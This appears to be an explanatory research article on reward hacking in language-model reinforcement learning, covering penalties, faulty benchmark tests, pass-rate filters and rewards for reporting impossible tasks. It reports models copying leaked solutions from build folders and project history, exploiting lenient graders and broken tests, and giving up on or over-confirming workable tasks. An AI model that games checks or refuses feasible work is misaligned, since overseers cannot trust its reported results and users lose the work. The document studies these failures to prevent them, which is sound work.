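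Developers of chatbots already use a similar penalty, but it compares only the actions that the two policies choose in each state. Small differences can add up. A robot that steers slightly to the left at every step chooses nearly the same actions as one that drives straight, but it goes in a circle. *Correlated Proxies* reports such a case in a simulator of diabetes treatment. Because the reward counted the cost of insulin, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

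The experiments compared the two kinds of penalty in five environments, with five training runs for each setting. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
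| Diabetes treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| A robot that waters tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| A chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same penalty |

The chatbot writes one answer to each prompt, so its actions don't affect which prompts it sees next, and the two penalties are identical. They would differ for a model that works through a programming task over many turns.

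Without a penalty, all five policies ended up worse than the base policies they were meant to improve. The base policies show that better behaviour was achievable, so impossible goals can't explain the failures. The penalty on states and actions prevented this decline in the four environments where the two penalties differ, though it sometimes limited improvement too. In the pandemic simulator, a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, so the penalty prevented most of the possible improvement. The results slightly overstate the method's performance because they are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer couldn't observe.

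#### The penalty applied to language models

On an impossible task, honest answers earn no extra reward whatever the model does, so a penalty for departing from the base model's behaviour makes that behaviour the default. A hack has to earn more reward than the penalty takes away. In Prime Intellect's forest stories, raising the share that contain "Tuesday" from 0.16% to half would mean a χ² of at least 155, compared with about 15 for "midnight". The penalty grows with the square root of χ², so it would be roughly three times as large for "Tuesday".

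Penalizing a new model for departing from its base model does little to discourage a hack that is already common in the base model. If the base model passes half of its impossible tasks by taking shortcuts, as GPT-5 did on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, keeping the new model close to it preserves the shortcuts. The strength of the penalty also matters. Wong and colleagues included the usual penalty on actions when they trained Qwen3-4B, but reward hacking still took over in most runs on the easier problems and in every run on the harder ones.

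## Language-model training in practice: faulty tasks, filters and rewarded refusals

Developers who train a language model to write programs often base the reward on unit tests, which run the program and compare its results with the expected ones. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists such tests among the usual sources of reward. Tests that reject correct programs can make a task impossible by accident. *ImpossibleBench* contains deliberately broken tasks, but ordinary collections also contain many that were faulty from the start.

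### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repairs taken from open-source projects. The model sees a description of a problem and the unrepaired code, but not the tests. In 2024, OpenAI had experts choose these 500 from 1,699 candidates, with three reviewing each candidate.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review. The company picked out 138 problems, or 27.6% of the 500, that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers then examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 problems:

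| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the solution that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a working repair fails if the function has a different name. In another, the tests check three bug fixes that the original programmers made at once, but the description covers only one of them.

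The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The other 362 problems may also contain faults, but OpenAI chose the 138 because models struggled with them, so the fault rate among the rest is probably lower. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrongly applied the 59.4% figure to the entire benchmark.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

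Some of these broken tasks are possible but have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. A designer who removed only impossible tasks would leave these in, even though they are where a model can most easily earn reward for unfinished work.

Both audits cover benchmarks, which developers use to test models rather than train them, so the share of faulty tasks in a training set could be higher or lower. But some training tasks come from the same kind of source, and checking them this carefully would be expensive. At six engineers per task, a set of 5,000 tasks would need 30,000 reviews.

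#### What a verified solution proves

A safeguard that takes less work is to require a reference solution that passes the tests. SWE-bench already had this check. Its tests should fail on the original code and pass once the programmers' own repair is in place. The faults got through because a reference solution proves that some program can pass, but not that anyone could write it from the description alone. For example, a test that requires the name "get_annotation" accepts the original repair, which uses that name.

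A successful attempt by a model doesn't prove that a task can be solved from its description. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A filter that keeps every task with at least one success would keep this one, even though a model without that memory would have to guess the parameter.

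### Dropping tasks that always fail or always pass

Many developers select tasks by pass rate instead of auditing them. The main reason comes from the way their algorithms score attempts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, have the model attempt each task eight times, then subtract from each attempt's reward the average reward of the other seven:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other seven rewards) / 7.

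If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the resulting scores A are:

| Attempts that pass | Score of each pass | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 1 | −0.14 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.14 | −1 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score is zero, so the task contributes nothing to the gradient. Some algorithms also divide the scores by their standard deviation, but this doesn't make equal scores differ.

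*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe that later ones build on, therefore keeps drawing tasks until it has filled the batch with ones that have at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The success bounds that Florensa and colleagues set for robot goals work in much the same way. The filter's stated purpose is to steady the gradients and speed up training, and the model reached the same performance sooner with it.

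The filter could also weaken a hack when there is an auxiliary reward. In Prime Intellect's experiment with the word "silver", an answer containing the word scored higher than the others in its group when every answer had failed the visible checks. The DAPO filter counts correct answers, so it would discard such a group, and the group would not reinforce the word. A filter that discards only groups with identical total rewards would keep it, because the hidden reward for the word makes the totals differ. The DAPO filter would still keep tasks that the model sometimes passes, and "silver" spread on those too.

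#### Hard tasks and rare successes

As with the robot goals, a few attempts can make a hard task look impossible. A model that solves a task 5% of the time fails all eight attempts about 66% of the time. The DAPO filter applies to one batch at a time, so the task can come back later. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter still biases training towards tasks of medium difficulty, and instead gives harder tasks more attempts. With 64 attempts, the same model would succeed at least once 96% of the time.

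*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the DAPO filter but gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard tasks. More attempts and extra weight both make sense if the grader is reliable, but only a hack can pass an impossible task. On such a task, more attempts make the model more likely to find the hack, and the extra weight makes it learn the hack faster.

The filter doesn't always help learning either. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the model improved less with the filter than without it. The filter also used more computation, because the model generated answers that the filter then discarded.

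To find out whether the filter reduces reward hacking, someone would have to train the same model with and without it and count the hacks. No developer seems to have published such a comparison.

### Tasks that the model passes by copying the answer

Zhang and colleagues give an example of what a pass-rate filter can miss. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B on several kinds of work. In one set of tasks, CodeWorld, the model had to add features to existing software from a requirements document. It earned 1 point if all the required tests passed and nothing otherwise.

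In one early run, the model used leaked solutions in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward. An attempt that used a leaked solution was therefore about five times as likely to earn reward as one that did not.

The leaks came from working code left in the environment. The model found finished versions in build folders, installed packages and duplicate source directories, and copied them into place. In software repair tasks, it sometimes used a standard command to look up the original fix in the project's history. All of these tasks were reachable, since the leaked files contained working solutions. Working code shows that a task is solvable, but the model can use it as a shortcut if the designer leaves it where the model can find it.

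Zhang and colleagues repaired the environment by deleting the project history that contained fixes, along with the build folders, installed copies and duplicate directories. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals before grading, so the model couldn't gain anything by editing them. They don't report how often the model copied solutions after the repair.

#### How a filter treats a task with a leak

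If the model copies the answer in two of eight attempts and fails the other six, the pass rate is 25%. The DAPO filter would keep this task, and each copied solution would score 0.86.

The sampling rule that Zhang and colleagues use would even favour it. They reserve 20% of the attempts for tasks that the model has never solved, 60% for those it has solved at least once, and 20% for tasks from earlier stages of training. Within the 60%, a task with a recent pass rate of p gets the weight

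w = exp[−(p − 0.25)² / (2 × 0.25²)].

This is 1 when the model passes two of eight attempts, 0.61 when it passes four, and 0.01 when it passes all eight. The rule therefore concentrates on a hack while the model is still learning it, and largely stops doing so once the hack works every time.

Because of the reserved 20%, Zhang and colleagues also don't restrict training to tasks within the model's current ability. In a comparison on CodeWorld, 2,559 of 3,096 tasks had gone unsolved in eight screening attempts. After 25 training steps, a model trained on tasks drawn uniformly had solved 33 of these, and one trained with the sampling rule had solved 15. Unless some leaks remained, at least the tasks solved after training were reachable, and deleting every task left unsolved in screening would have removed them.

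The model trained with the sampling rule nevertheless did slightly better on a separate benchmark. Its programs passed 42.9% of the tests on average, compared with 39.8% for the model trained with uniform sampling. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.2 to 8.5 percentage points.

#### A grader that was too lenient

In training on office tasks, such as managing calendars and email, another language model did part of the grading and gave too little weight to malformed commands. At step 93, one attempt earned the full reward although the software had rejected 90 of its commands. By step 95, every office attempt used in training contained rejected commands, and the reward soon collapsed.

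Zhang and colleagues first deducted 0.1 points for each malformed command and resumed training from an earlier version of the model, but performance deteriorated again at step 146. They then shortened the attempts, but the reward collapsed again at step 187. Finally, they ended any attempt at its first malformed command and gave it no reward. With this rule, training stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. They treat the collapse as a separate problem from reward hacking, but it too went away only after they changed what earned reward, with the tasks left as they were.

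### A filter that was meant to stop hacking

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, did filter tasks specifically to prevent reward hacking. Their aim was to teach a model which tasks it can and can't do:

1. The model writes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself.
2. It judges each task eight times as feasible or infeasible.
3. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. If seven of the eight judgments are "infeasible", the reward is 7/8.
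4. Training updates the model with these rewards, and the process repeats.

Kale and Dhami noticed that the models began to write tasks that were too simple or too complex, using phrases that made agreement likely. For example, a model that handles only text will readily agree that it can't generate an image. Such a task earns a high reward but teaches the model little about its limits.

Kale and Dhami therefore discarded tasks that contained keywords such as "image" or "video", as well as near-copies of earlier tasks and badly formed text. The keyword rule removes some of the most obviously impossible tasks, but the method still depends on having other impossible tasks. They don't report a run without the filter, so they can't show how much hacking it prevented.

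After 30 rounds, both models were better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones on an outside test. On a score that balances misses against false alarms, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 56.1% to 63.1% and Qwen 2.5 7B from 62.2% to 68.3%.

The reward depends only on whether the model's eight judgments of a task agree, so a model that wrongly calls a task infeasible all eight times earns the full reward. According to the listed settings, the model also judges tasks at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from its answers. The eight judgments would then nearly always agree, and almost every task would earn the maximum. This makes it hard to tell what the reward contributed to the improvement.

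### Rewarding a model for reporting an impossible task

The opposite approach is to keep impossible tasks in training and reward the model for saying that they can't be done. The argument for this is that users will also ask for impossible things, and a model trained only on solvable tasks has never been rewarded for saying that a task can't be done.

Erziev (2025) wrote 40 impossible requests for *BSBench*, including one for a program that draws a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8. All the models he tested often tried to answer instead of saying that the request was impossible. He suggests using such requests to detect reward hacking, because a model that claims to have completed one has either made a mistake or cheated. He also suggests using them to teach models when to stop, but he didn't train any.

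Developers already use impossible tasks to test their own models. Anthropic (2025) included a set called Claude Code Impossible Tasks in its system card, a report on safety tests, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It later corrected the results. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. These were the lowest rates of the models compared. They don't show what caused the improvement, since the models differ in much more than whether they trained on impossible tasks.

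#### Reporting, trying and cheating

Suppose an accepted program earns 1 point, a correct report that a task is impossible earns R points, and a wrong report earns nothing. Suppose also that the model can cheat successfully on every task and can solve 60% of the possible ones without cheating.

If the model can tell which tasks are impossible, it earns R by reporting one and 1 by cheating on it, so reporting is better whenever R is above 1. On a possible task, honest work earns 0.6 on average and cheating still earns 1. The best policy is then to report the impossible tasks and cheat on the rest, so the reward for reporting stops hacking only on the impossible tasks.

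If half the tasks are impossible and the model can't tell which, reporting every task as impossible earns R/2 on average. This beats the reward of 1 for cheating only if R is above 2. Honest work earns just 0.3, so a reward that large would lead the model to report every task as impossible. Without a better grader, the designer gets a model that either cheats or refuses every task.

Rewarded reports and reliable graders work best together. If the designer protects the tests so that cheating no longer works, a much smaller R is enough, because reporting then only has to earn more than a failed attempt.

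*OpenAI prompts AI models to 'confess' when they cheat* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write a separate account, after answering, of whether it had followed its instructions. The training process scores this account only on its honesty, separately from the main answer, so an honest admission of cheating raises the model's reward. A model that cheats and admits it may also keep the reward for cheating. The method helps developers find hacks, but doesn't by itself reduce the reward for hacking.

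#### The cost of giving up too early

Even when cheating is impossible, rewarding reports can make a model give up on hard tasks. Suppose the model thinks a task is impossible with probability q, and would solve it with probability p if it were possible. A correct report earns 1 point and a wrong one costs c points. Reporting earns q − (1 − q)c on average, while trying earns (1 − q)p. Reporting is better when

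q > (p + c) / (1 + p + c).

| Chance of solving the task if it is possible | Model gives up above this q, no penalty | With a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong report |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 58% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 38% |

Without a penalty for wrongly reporting a task as impossible, the model does best to give up on a hard task that is 90% likely to be possible. If it gives up, it gets no practice at such tasks and p stays low. The weak navigation robot is in much the same position, since it would earn more by quitting than by trying. The penalty reduces the problem but also makes the model slower to report tasks that really are impossible.

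A model that called every request impossible would get a perfect score on *BSBench*, because the test contains only impossible tasks. Developers therefore also have to measure how often a model stops when it should carry on. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, includes a test for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", a fault that OpenAI had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

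A designer who breaks the tests on purpose knows which tasks are impossible, but tasks that are impossible by accident, like the 82 in SWE-bench Verified, are not labelled. Their grader is built to test programs, so it counts an honest report that the task is impossible as a failure. If each of eight attempts is scored against the average of the other seven and only one passes, by cheating, it scores 1 and an honest report scores −0.14, so training discourages honest reports.
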